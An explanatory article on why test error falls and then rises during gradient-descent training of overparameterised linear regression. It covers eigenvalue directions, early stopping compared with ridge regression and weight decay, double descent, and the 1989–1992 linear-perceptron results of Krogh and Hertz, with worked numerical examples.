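# Early stopping and the rise and fall of test error in overparameterised linear regression

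## What is being trained, and how is its error measured?

Linear regression predicts one number from a list of others. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and training chooses the weights to bring the predictions close to known answers. A model with more weights than training examples is overparameterised. Neural networks are routinely overparameterised, although classical statisticians warned against such models. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, give the example of VGG, an image-recognition network with 155 million parameters that works well after training on 1.2 million images.

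When an overparameterised model is trained in small steps on noisy labels, its error on the training examples falls to zero. Its error on new examples usually falls for a while and then rises, and under some conditions it falls again. Early stopping means ending training before the training error reaches its minimum, in the hope that the error on new examples is near its low point. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) traces the method back to at least 1974 in applied mathematics and 1989 in neural networks. Linear regression is a good setting for studying early stopping because a short formula gives the weights at every moment of training.

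### A teacher, a student and some noise

Measuring a model's error exactly requires knowing the right answer, so theorists usually invent one. Advani and Saxe use a "teacher", a linear model with N weights drawn at random. They also draw P random inputs, each a list of N numbers, use the teacher's weights to compute a weighted sum of each, and add random noise to every sum. A second linear model, the "student", also has N weights and trains on the P inputs and their noisy sums.

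The ratio α = P/N is the number of examples divided by the number of weights. In one of Advani and Saxe's simulations, N is 300 and P is 150, so α is one half and the student is overparameterised. The other quantity that matters is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. In that simulation, the teacher's weights have variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.2, so the SNR is 5. The inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. Each number in an input has variance 1/N, so the average squared length of an example is 1 for any number of weights.

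The training error is the average squared gap between the student's predictions and the noisy answers on the P training examples. The test error, or generalisation error, is the expected squared gap on new examples from the same source. For isotropic inputs with this scaling, it depends only on how far the student's weights are from the teacher's:

test error = (1/N) × [sum over all weights of (teacher's weight − student's weight)²] + noise variance

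A student with all its weights at zero therefore starts, on average, with a test error of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would still have a test error of 0.2, because the noise in a new answer is unpredictable. No model can get below this noise floor, however much data it has. Some authors subtract the floor before plotting; Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, calls what remains the excess risk. A curve that approaches zero in one paper may therefore show the same result as a curve that approaches 0.2 in another.

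### Gradient descent from zero

Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights. At each step, it subtracts the student's prediction from the noisy answer for every training example. It then multiplies each example's input by this difference and by a small number, the step size, and adds the results to the weights.

A model with two weights and a single training example illustrates the process. The input is (0.6, 0.8), the answer is 1, the weights start at (0, 0), and the step size is 0.1. The first prediction is 0, so the residual (the answer minus the prediction) is 1, and the first step moves the weights to (0.06, 0.08). The prediction is now 0.1 and the residual is 0.9. Each step removes a tenth of the residual, so the next one leaves 0.81. The weights move in a straight line towards (0.6, 0.8), where the prediction is exactly 1.

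The step size complicates calculations, so theorists remove it by using gradient flow, the limit of infinitely many infinitely small steps. Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so 50 steps of size 0.1 bring training to t = 5. In the example, those 50 steps leave 0.5% of the miss, and gradient flow at t = 5 leaves 0.7%. The approximation improves as the steps shrink. Ali and colleagues give a bound on the gap that is proportional to the step size, and Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, found excellent agreement in simulations of a somewhat richer model when the steps were small.

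### Directions and eigenvalues

With many weights and many examples, the errors interact, and the calculation looks too hard to do. It becomes manageable if we follow certain combinations of weights instead of individual ones.

The weights are a point in a space with N dimensions. For any arrow of length one in that space, we can measure how far each of the P training inputs extends along it, square these lengths and add them up. The sum is large when the inputs vary strongly along the arrow. For any set of inputs, there are N perpendicular arrows along which gradient descent acts separately, so the student's error along one doesn't affect its progress along another. These are the eigenvectors of the inputs' correlation matrix, the N-by-N matrix whose entries are the products of each pair of input components, summed over the examples. From now on, "direction" means one of these eigenvectors,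 and the sum for a direction is its eigenvalue, λ.

Along a direction with λ above zero, the training error is smallest at one particular value, the least-squares answer. Gradient flow moves the student towards it at a speed equal to λ times the remaining distance, just as a cup of coffee cools at a speed proportional to how much hotter it is than the room. Starting from zero, the solution is

student's value at time t = (1 − exp(−λt)) × least-squares answer

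where exp(−λt) is the number 2.718… raised to the power −λt. It starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. The factor in front is the fraction of the least-squares answer that training has learned by time t, and the eigenvalue decides how fast it grows.

| Training time t | Fraction learned, λ = 1 | Fraction learned, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 63% |
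| 500 | practically 100% | 99.3% |

A direction with a hundredth of the eigenvalue takes a hundred times as long to learn. At t = 5, training has almost finished along the λ = 1 direction and has barely begun along the λ = 0.01 direction. Stopping then is useful because the least-squares solution is the teacher's value plus an error from the noise, and that error tends to be larger along the directions with small λ, which the model has barely fitted. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* describes it as a convenient coincidence that the directions gradient descent learns most slowly are also the most sensitive to noise.

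### Frozen directions and the many exact fits

When there are fewer examples than dimensions (P < N), some eigenvalues are exactly zero. P examples span at most P independent directions, so the training inputs have no component along the remaining N − P. Along these directions the formula gives a learned fraction of 1 − exp(0) = 0 at every time t, so they are frozen. They make up a fraction 1 − α of the total, which is 150 out of 300 in Advani and Saxe's example. This observation goes back at least to Krogh and Hertz's *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), which solves a noise-free version of the same model.

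Training never changes the student's weights along the frozen directions. If the student starts from zero, those weights stay at zero while the teacher's have variance 1, so the frozen half of the directions adds 0.5 to the average test error. With the noise floor of 0.2, the average error cannot fall below 0.7, whatever the stopping time. If the starting weights are random with variance 1, Advani and Saxe's formula doubles the frozen contribution to 1.0, because the random values remain after training. The starting point therefore matters a lot when data are scarce, which is why most of the theory assumes a start at zero.

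Frozen directions also explain why an overparameterised model has many perfect solutions. Changing the weights along a frozen direction leaves every training prediction unchanged, so any exact fit yields infinitely many others. In the two-weight example, the frozen direction is (−0.8, 0.6). Adding it to (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.2, 1.4), which also predicts 1. Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, compare the exact fits to the floor of a valley in the error surface, where training error is zero. They point out that the training set contains no information for choosing among these points.

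Gradient descent nevertheless ends at one particular point, and Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, prove which one in a few lines. The argument runs as follows:

- Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Starting from zero, the weights are therefore always a combination of training inputs and have no component along a frozen direction.
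- With a small enough step size, the training error converges to its minimum, which for an overparameterised model is generally an exact fit.
- Only one exact fit has no frozen component. Every other one consists of this fit plus something at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem it must be longer.

Gradient descent therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example this is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, while another exact fit, (−0.2, 1.4), has length 1.41. More generally, gradient descent converges to the exact fit closest to where it started, as *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) sets out for linear regression before turning to harder models. When it starts from zero, the closest exact fit is the one with the smallest norm.

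Training to the end gives the minimum-norm solution, which is zero in the frozen directions, where there are no data. Zero is the best guess available there when the teacher's weights are random and as likely to be negative as positive. But the solution overfits along all the other directions, because it reproduces every noisy training answer exactly and so contains the noise in full.

### Ridge regression

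The standard remedy for taking the data too literally is ridge regression. Instead of the squared training errors alone, it minimises

sum of squared training errors + γ × sum of squared weights

where the strength γ sets the price of large weights. Ridge regression involves no clock. Its solution along a direction with eigenvalue λ is a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of the least-squares answer, which is close to 1 where λ is much larger than γ and close to 0 where λ is much smaller.

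Ridge regression acts much like early stopping. Ali and colleagues match the two by setting γ = 1/t. At t = 100, and so γ = 0.01, gradient flow recovers practically all of the answer along a λ = 1 direction, and ridge regression recovers 99%. Along a λ = 0.01 direction, they recover 63% and 50%. No choice of γ makes the two agree for every eigenvalue at once, so the methods are similar but not identical. They do agree at the extremes. For example, as γ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent from zero also converges to.

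The penalty can also be applied during training by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. Krogh and Hertz show that, given enough time, even a tiny amount of weight decay removes the part of the starting weights that lies in the frozen directions. Early stopping does not remove this part, so it relies on the starting weights being small.

### Three curves that look alike

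Much confusion about falling and rising test error comes from plots with the same vertical axis and different horizontal ones.

Early stopping concerns how test error changes with training time. The curve of error against time follows one student from its first step to its last, with the model and data fixed, so α is constant. If the error falls, rises and falls again, this is called epoch-wise double descent, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

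Plotting test error against model size takes a different experiment. The researcher keeps P fixed, trains many models with different numbers of weights, usually to the end of training, and plots only their final errors. "Double descent" without further qualification typically means that this curve falls, rises and falls again, as *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes. In linear regression the peak is near α = 1, the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough weights to fit every example exactly.

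Plotting test error against sample size means keeping the model the same and increasing the number of examples, P. Nakkiran did this for linear regression with 1,000 weights and found that, as P grew, the final test error fell, rose to a peak at 1,000 examples, and then fell again.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) show part of the connection between the model-size and training-time curves in a single figure. They trained image classifiers of many sizes for up to 4,000 epochs and plotted test error as a colour map, with model size on one axis and training time on the other. A cut at the last epoch gives the model-size curve, and a cut at one model size gives the training-time curve. Each point on the model-size curve is therefore the last point of one model's training-time curve.

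The curve of error against model size can have a different shape from the curve of error against training time. In Advani and Saxe's linear model, the final error peaks sharply as α varies, but the training-time curves shown for α = 1/2, 1 and 2 fall, rise and then level off without falling again. A peak against model size is therefore not evidence that training a given model for longer will bring its error back down.

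## Why does test error first fall and then rise?

In linear regression, test error as a function of training time is an average of simpler curves, one for each direction, plus the noise floor. Each curve has a short formula, which we can derive from how fast training moves the student along that direction and how far the least-squares answer is from the teacher's value. The factor 1 − exp(−λt) already gives the speed.

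### How noise enters the least-squares answer

Take one direction with an eigenvalue λ above zero. Write a₁, a₂ and so on for the components of the training inputs along it, so that λ = a₁² + a₂² + …, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the noisy answers. The least-squares answer along this direction is

(a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + …) / λ

Each y is the teacher's weighted sum plus some noise. The teacher's values along all the other directions drop out of this expression, because the products of the inputs' components along two different eigenvectors add up to zero. That leaves

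least-squares answer = teacher's value + (a₁ × noise₁ + a₂ × noise₂ + …) / λ

The noises are independent, so the variance of the sum in brackets is λ times the noise variance. Dividing the sum by λ divides its variance by λ², so the least-squares answer differs from the teacher's value by an error with variance (noise variance)/λ.

With a noise variance of 0.2, as in Advani and Saxe's simulations, the error in the learned weight has variance 0.2 along a direction with λ = 1 and 20 along one with λ = 0.01. The teacher's weights have variance 1, so along the weak direction the error is typically four or five times as large as the weight the student is trying to learn. Because the inputs barely vary along that direction, fitting even a small discrepancy in the answers takes a large weight.

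### The formula for test error over time

At time t the student has covered a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the way from zero to the least-squares answer. Subtracting its value from the teacher's gives

gap = exp(−λt) × teacher's value − (1 − exp(−λt)) × noise error

The test error depends on the square of this gap. Squaring produces a cross term, the product of the teacher's value and the noise error, which averages to zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the teacher. Dividing the rest by the variance of the teacher's weights leaves

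error along a direction = exp(−2λt) + (1 − exp(−λt))² / (λ·SNR)

The term exp(−2λt) is the signal that the student has not yet learned. It starts at 1 and shrinks to zero. The other term is the noise that the student has absorbed so far, which starts at zero and grows to 1/(λ·SNR). Because the directions are perpendicular, their squared gaps simply add up, so the test error for isotropic inputs is the average of this expression over all N directions, plus the noise floor of 1/SNR. (Everything is now in units of the teacher's weight variance.)

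Advani and Saxe derive the formula for Gaussian weights and noise, but Ali and colleagues point out that only the means and variances matter, so the distributions need not be Gaussian. The formula averages over many possible teachers and noises, but it also describes real runs well. In Advani and Saxe's simulations with 300 weights, the measured test errors from 20 trials matched the predicted curve at α = 1/2, 1 and 2.

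Along any one direction, gradient descent learns signal and noise at the same speed, since both are multiplied by 1 − exp(−λt). Test error still falls at first because it depends on the squares of the unlearned signal and the absorbed noise. When the student has learned 1% of the least-squares answer along a direction, the squared unlearned signal has fallen by about 2%, while the squared noise has reached only one ten-thousandth of its final size. Noise therefore adds almost no error at first, even along a direction where it will eventually add a lot.

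### The best moment for a single direction

Setting the derivative of the error along a direction to zero gives the time at which it is smallest:

t* = ln(1 + λ·SNR) / λ

The error at t* is 1/(1 + λ·SNR), and if training continues indefinitely it rises to 1/(λ·SNR). Advani and Saxe derive the same time in a different way. The best ridge penalty in this model has strength γ = 1/SNR, and t* is when gradient flow has learned the same fraction of the direction as ridge regression would with that penalty.

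The product λ·SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio along a direction with eigenvalue λ. This is because the signal in the training answers along that direction has variance λ times that of the teacher's weights, while the noise has the ordinary noise variance. When the ratio is 5, the data along that direction are mostly signal. When it is 0.05, the noise variance is twenty times the signal variance, and the student should give the data almost no weight.

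Along each direction, an untrained student has an error of 1, and training to the end gives an error of 1/(λ·SNR). When λ·SNR is below 1, training to the end is therefore worse than not training along that direction at all.

Since ln(1 + x) is always smaller than x, the formula also implies that a direction's best moment t* is always smaller than the SNR, however weak the direction. Until the strongest direction reaches its best moment, every direction is still improving, so the test error can only fall. Once t has passed the SNR, every direction that learns at all is past its best moment, so the test error can only rise. The lowest test error lies somewhere in between. Ali and colleagues remark that an exact formula for the best overall time looks difficult to derive, and the average can even have several minima in this window, as Baldi and Chauvin found in 1991.

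### A strong direction and a weak one

Suppose a student has two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the SNR is 5. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, eigenvalues as small as 0.01 are typical when there are about as many examples as weights. The noise floor is 1/5 = 0.2.

Along the strong direction, λ·SNR is 5 and the best time to stop is ln(6) = 1.79. By then the student has learned five sixths of the least-squares answer, and the error has fallen from 1 to 1/6, or 0.167. The remaining error consists of 0.028 from unlearned signal and 0.139 from fitted noise. If training continues, the error gradually rises and levels off at 0.2.

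Along the weak direction, λ·SNR is 0.05. The best time to stop is t = ln(1.05)/0.01 = 4.88, when the student has learned just under 5% of the least-squares solution and the error has fallen from 1 to its minimum of 0.952. The error is back at 1 by t = 10 and ends at 20.

| Training time t | Error, λ = 1 | Error, λ = 0.01 | Test error (average plus 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.982 | 0.80 |
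| 2 | 0.168 | 0.969 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.197 | 0.952 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 8.13 | 4.36 |
| 500 | 0.200 | 19.7 | 10.2 |
| for ever | 0.200 | 20 | 10.3 |

In the last column, nearly all of the fall comes from the strong direction within the first two units of time, while nearly all of the rise comes from the weak direction, mostly after t = 100. The strong direction also overfits, but its error rises by only 0.033 from its lowest point, compared with 19 for the weak direction. Stopping anywhere between t = 1 and t = 10 gives a test error of 0.80 or less, so the stopping time doesn't need to be exact in this example.

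Whatever the eigenvalues, test error can become very large only after a very long training run. At time t, the noise absorbed along a direction is t/SNR multiplied by (1 − exp(−x))²/x, where x = λt. The second factor is at most about 0.41. With SNR = 5, each direction can therefore have absorbed at most about 0.08 of noise at t = 1 and 0.82 at t = 10.

The training error keeps falling, so it does not show when the test error starts to rise. Advani and Saxe show that each direction's contribution to the training error shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), whether the student is fitting signal or noise. In the example, 95% of what remains to be fitted along the weak direction is noise, and fitting it lowers the training error just as fitting signal would.

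### When there is nothing to absorb

Although the weakest nonzero directions do the most harm, a frozen direction (λ = 0) absorbs no noise, and its error stays at 1. For small λ, the absorbed noise at time t is approximately λt²/SNR, which goes to zero with λ.

A direction with λ = 0.0001 has a final error of 2,000, but at t = 10 its error is 1.00, practically the same as that of a frozen direction. Its error becomes large only when t reaches the thousands. The harm comes from training long enough to fit directions whose eigenvalues are small but not zero.

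The rise also disappears if the answers contain no noise. The SNR is then infinite, the absorbed noise is zero, and every direction contributes only exp(−2λt), which keeps falling. This is why test error falls throughout training in the noise-free model that Krogh and Hertz solved in 1990.

Even without noise, test error can rise during training, depending on the inputs and the teacher. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, show that the noise-free part of the error always falls, on average, if the teacher's weights are spread evenly over all directions. They also give a case where it rises for a while. In that case, the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others (the eigenvalues of the true input covariance differ by a factor of 32), the teacher's weights are largest where the inputs vary least, and there are 16 weights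 for every 15 training examples.

With anisotropic inputs, test error can rise even while every gap is shrinking, because the gaps along different directions do not contribute to it separately. A gap along one direction can partly cancel the effect of a gap along another, and this cancellation disappears as training closes the gap that shrinks faster.

The converse, that noise always makes test error rise, holds in plain linear regression because every direction with λ above zero eventually trains past the point where its error is lowest. It fails for some richer models that can still be solved direction by direction. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, study a classification task in which some training labels follow a linear rule and the others are coin flips. They train a kernel method, which amounts to linear regression on many nonlinear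 functions of the inputs.

When the inputs have very many components, the nonlinear functions add the same constant, b, to every eigenvalue that sets the speed of training. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the student ends at a fraction λ/(λ + b) of the least-squares answer, which is the ridge formula with γ = b. The student still fits every training label exactly, including those set by coin flips, but it does so using the nonlinear functions, which barely affect its predictions for new inputs.

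If b is small, test error still falls and then rises. If b is large, test error falls until the student fits the training data exactly, though that fit isn't the best one available. At one value in between, the end of training gives a lower error than any stopping time for any kernel in the family. Early stopping is therefore necessary in plain linear regression because there is noise and the student can fit it only with the weights it uses for prediction.

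### Bias and variance over time

Ali and colleagues prove that the unlearned signal is the squared bias and the absorbed noise is the variance. If a thousand students learn from the same teacher on the same inputs, each with its own draw of the noise, bias is the gap between the teacher's value and the students' average. Variance measures how widely the students scatter around that average.

Along the weak direction of the example, the average student at t = 10 has learned 9.5% of the teacher's value, and individual students vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.43, where a typical teacher weight is 1. At the end of training, the average student matches the teacher exactly, but the standard deviation has grown to 4.5, so almost every individual student is far off. The lack of bias is therefore of little use to someone who has only one data set and can train only one student.

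In the textbook version of this trade-off, bias falls and variance rises as the model gets bigger. Here the model's size is fixed, and longer training has this effect instead. A student stopped at t = 5 can use its strong directions freely but its weak ones hardly at all, so it is a simpler model than the same student at t = 500.

The trade-off over time also appears in richer linear models. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026), simulations averaged over 100 training sets show bias falling and variance rising, with the lowest test error where the two balance. The best stopping time is also earlier when the data are noisier, as in the single-direction formula, where t* shrinks as the SNR does.

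### One sample used repeatedly, or fresh examples

The noise error in the least-squares answer, (a₁ × noise₁ + a₂ × noise₂ + …)/λ, is a number fixed by the training set. Every pass over the set moves the student towards the same wrong value, and along a weak direction it takes many passes to reach it.

If each step instead uses new examples, the noise pushes the student's weights up at one step and down at another, and the average push is towards the teacher's values. Advani and Saxe conclude that overtraining is impossible in this setting, because each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which test error falls. The random pushes still leave some jitter in the weights, which smaller steps reduce.

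Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. It normally goes through the same training set many times instead of using fresh data for each update, so the analysis of a fixed sample still applies.

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, follow the transition from one case to the other in a linear model with randomly mixed inputs. Early in training on a fixed sample of P examples, the gap between test and training error is of order 1/P, so the student model behaves almost as if its data were fresh. The gap grows gradually as training reuses the examples, and overfitting begins later with larger samples. When every batch is fresh, only training time and model size limit the student's performance, not the size of the data set.

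Repeating data therefore helps at first. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study linear regression with many more examples than weights, and estimate how much fresh data a single pass would need to match K passes over P examples, with the step size tuned in both cases. As long as K is much smaller than the logarithm of P, the single pass needs about K times as much data, so a repeated example helps nearly as much as a new one. Beyond that point the benefit levels off, at a multiple that grows with the logarithm of P. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) also finds that, under certain conditions on the eigenvalues, K passes can match one pass over K times as much data.

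The same comparison is possible for neural networks, given enough data. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained image classifiers on 50,000 synthetic images for 100 passes, and identical ones on 5 million images for a single pass, which takes the same number of steps. Test performance stayed close until the networks with the fixed sample had almost no training error. After that point, a network with a fixed sample practically stops changing, while one with fresh data can go on improving. For 500 randomly chosen architectures, the final difference was often within 3%. This is good evidence about the first fall in test error but weaker evidence about the rise, because the labels came from a classifier with 98.5% accuracy and so contained little noise to fit.

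Overfitting sets in slowly in least squares, but repeated passes over the data can do far more harm in other problems. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) studies general convex problems, where the training error has a single valley but need not be a sum of squares. It shows that, in the worst case, one extra pass over the data can take a student from near-optimal test error to an error no better than a trivial guess. This jump cannot happen in the linear model, because the noise absorbed along any direction is at most 0.41 × t/SNR and so has to build up over time.

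## What did Krogh and Hertz predict?

Between 1989 and 1992, physicists worked out most of the formula for how test error changes during training in the linear model, which they called the linear perceptron. They often plotted their results against α, the number of examples per weight.

Earlier work had already found problems at α = 1, where the number of examples equals the number of weights. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the first sign to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on artificial data using the minimum-norm solution. The final error peaked at α = 1 and was lower on both sides. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, attributed the overfitting to the spread of the eigenvalues. In 1990 Opper and colleagues supplied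 the first theory of the peak, for models with very many weights.

The other sign was slow learning. Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson (1989) calculated how long a linear model takes to learn random patterns and found a transition at P = N. Opper (1989) showed that the learning time grows as 1/(1 − α)² when α approaches 1. Neither result describes how the error on new examples changes during training. Anders Krogh and John Hertz studied that problem in 1990.

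### Learning from a perfect teacher

In the 1990 paper the teacher makes no mistakes. Each input component is +1 or −1 at random, and the student starts from zero. The scaling matches Advani and Saxe's, so the gap between student and teacher along a direction shrinks as exp(−λt), and the test error is the average of exp(−2λt) over all directions. With very many weights this average becomes an integral:

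test error at time t = ∫ ρ(λ) exp(−2λt) dλ

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues, which says what share of the directions has eigenvalues near λ. For random inputs it follows the Marchenko-Pastur law:

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πλ), with λ₊ = (1 + √α)² and λ₋ = (1 − √α)²

All the nonzero eigenvalues lie between λ₋ and λ₊. When α is below 1, a fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues are zero, one for each frozen direction.

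Krogh and Hertz predicted that error along the frozen directions never shrinks, so the final test error is 1 − α when α is below 1 and zero when α is above 1. The speed of the last stage of learning depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, λ₋. They define the relaxation time as 1/λ₋ = 1/(√α − 1)², which is how long the gap along the slowest direction takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size.

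| α | Smallest nonzero eigenvalue | Relaxation time | Final test error, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.011 | 90 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 380 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.0091 | 110 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.8 | 0 |

A student with 300 weights can therefore learn the teacher exactly from 300 examples, although there are about 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. Krogh and Hertz point out that this is less remarkable than it looks, because N points are enough to fix a plane in N dimensions. But learning is very slow when there are only just enough examples. Physicists call this critical slowing down and see it in many systems near a phase transition, such as a magnet close to the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

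At α = 1 exactly, the error doesn't even decay exponentially. Close to zero, the eigenvalue density there is approximately 1/(π√λ), and putting this into the integral gives

test error at time t ≈ 1/√(2πt)

This is because at time t the student has barely begun to learn along directions with eigenvalues much below 1/t, and the share of such directions shrinks only as 1/√t. At t = 20 the error is still about 0.09, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes 100 times as long. Slightly above α = 1, the error follows the same slow curve until t reaches the relaxation time, then decays exponentially. Krogh and Hertz suggest using 1.5 times as many examples as weights to avoid the problem.

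*Eigenvalues of covariance matrices* (1991) similarly derived the learning time from the eigenvalue spectrum, and used the result to justify inputs that average zero. If the inputs share an offset, they vary very strongly along one direction. The large eigenvalue for that direction forces gradient descent to take small steps, which slows learning along all the other directions.

### Random starting weights and weight decay

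Krogh and Hertz then start the student from random weights. If w₀² is the variance of these weights relative to the teacher's, this multiplies the whole error curve by 1 + w₀², so the final error for α < 1 becomes (1 + w₀²)(1 − α). The relaxation times stay the same. With w₀ = 1 and fewer than half as many examples as weights, the fully trained student has a higher error than one with all its weights at zero.

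Weight decay removes the leftover starting weights and speeds up learning. A decay of strength γ adds γ to every eigenvalue that sets the speed of training, so the relaxation time becomes 1/((√α − 1)² + γ). This is finite even at α = 1, where it equals 5 for γ = 0.2.

Weight decay also leaves a permanent error, because it keeps pulling the student's weights towards zero. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the student never learns a fraction γ/(λ + γ) of the teacher's value. At α = 1 and γ = 0.2, the noise-free final error is 0.22 instead of zero. So for a student that starts from zero and has a perfect teacher, weight decay speeds up learning but reduces final accuracy.

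### Noise in the training process

In their 1990 paper, Krogh and Hertz add noise to the weights, not to the training answers. Each weight gets a fresh random push at every moment of training, with variance 2T per unit of time. Along a direction with λ above zero, training pulls the student towards the teacher while the pushes drive it away, and the two balance at an extra error of T/λ.

Averaged over all directions, this error is T/(α − 1) for α above 1, so it is 5T at α = 1.2 and 50T at α = 1.02. Krogh and Hertz write its growth near the transition as 1/(√α − 1), which is the same up to a factor of about 2.

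Below α = 1, nothing pulls the student's weights back along the frozen directions, so they follow a random walk and the extra error grows without limit as 2T(1 − α)t. With T = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the pushes have added an error of about 1 by t = 100, as much as an untrained student's total error.

Fixed errors in the teacher's answers eventually add (noise variance)/λ to the test error along each direction, which is T/λ with the noise variance in place of T. The average added error above α = 1 is therefore (noise variance)/(α − 1), which also diverges at the transition. The two discoveries of 1989 are connected because the small eigenvalues near α = 1 slow learning and eventually produce the peak in test error.

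### An unreliable teacher

Krogh and Hertz (1992), in *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, added noise to the teacher's answers. With this noise, test error starts to increase after a finite training time, which they call overfitting. They calculated the error curves numerically for various settings and reported that a weight decay equal to the noise variance lowers the error and suppresses the rise.

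That the right strength should be the noise variance is not obvious. A plausible guess would be that weak directions, where noise does most damage, need a stronger decay than strong ones. Krogh and Hertz proved in their later weight-decay paper that they don't. Suppose the teacher's value along a direction is u. After long training with a decay of strength γ, the average squared gap is

(γ²u² + λ × noise variance) / (λ + γ)²

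The first term in the numerator is the signal that the decay suppresses, and the second is the noise that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives γ = (noise variance)/u². This value doesn't depend on the eigenvalue, so the same γ is best for every direction, whatever the spectrum of the inputs. The 1992 paper had shown this for only one spectrum.

The proof needs the teacher's weights u to be about equally large in all directions. If u is typically twice as large along one direction as along another, the best decay along the first is a quarter as strong, so no single γ is best for both. With random teacher weights of equal variance, the best γ is the noise variance divided by that variance, or 1/SNR. It equals the noise variance only when the teacher's weights have variance 1.

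The same algebra shows why the rise disappears. With weight decay, the student's value at time t is

λ/(λ + γ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + γ)t)) × least-squares answer

Along each direction, the fraction of the least-squares answer that the student has learned rises steadily from zero to λ/(λ + γ). When γ = 1/SNR, that end point is the fraction with the lowest test error, so the student's average test error can only fall during training. With weaker decay the fraction rises past this best value, and with stronger decay it stops below it.

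In the example with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and an SNR of 5, the matched decay is γ = 0.2. With this decay, the student's error along the weak direction settles at 0.952, the lowest possible value, instead of 20. It settles much sooner because the speed is 0.21 instead of 0.01. The final test error, including the noise floor, is 0.76, while the lowest a student without decay reaches at any time is about 0.77.

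With the full Marchenko-Pastur spectrum, decay matters most near the transition. Sollich (1994), in *Learning in large linear perceptrons and why the thermodynamic limit is relevant*, restates the 1992 formula for the final error, and for a noise variance of 0.2 it gives these values, with the noise floor left out:

| α | Perfect teacher, no decay | Noisy teacher, no decay | Noisy teacher, decay 0.2 |
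|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without weight decay, a student trained to convergence at α = 0.8 or 1.2 has a test error no lower than that of an untrained student. With the matched decay, the test error no longer peaks, and more data always lowers it.

### Does weight decay work outside the linear model?

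Krogh and Hertz extended the argument to networks with hidden layers by treating them as approximately linear near a solution. When the errors in the answers are small, the optimal weight decay is the same as in the linear case. They cautioned that the approximation holds only close to that solution, and that a nonlinear network may have several separate regions of weights that fit the training data exactly.

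They also ran an experiment on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English text. Their network had about 8,400 weights, and they trained it on 400 to 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. After 300 passes through the training set, a weight decay of 0.00008 had clearly reduced the squared error. The share of wrong phonemes (speech sounds) also fell, though by less. The networks with decay also reached a lower minimum error during training, so decay did more than prevent a late rise. Decays of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave nearly the same curves, which suggests that the strength needs no fine tuning, though they tested only one task and a small range of strengths.

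### Noise on inputs, weights and outputs

The 1992 paper also compares three places where fresh noise can enter during training, and the effects differ a lot.

Adding noise to the inputs can help. When a student has large weights, small changes in the input cause large errors in the prediction, so gradient descent on noisy inputs favours smaller weights. On average, this is equivalent to weight decay. If the noise variance is a fraction s² of the input variance, the equivalent decay strength is αs². At α = 0.5, an average decay of 0.2 requires s² = 0.4.

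Noise on the weights increases the error, especially below α = 1, where the weights follow a random walk along the frozen directions and the error keeps growing. Weight decay limits this growth too. With a decay of γ, the extra error along a frozen direction levels off at T/γ, which is 0.05 for T = 0.01 and γ = 0.2.

Noise on the output also degrades the student, but it affects the weights only through the training inputs, so it cannot change them along a frozen direction. Krogh and Hertz found that output noise acts much like noise on the weights above α = 1, where there are no frozen directions.

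### Small models and larger steps

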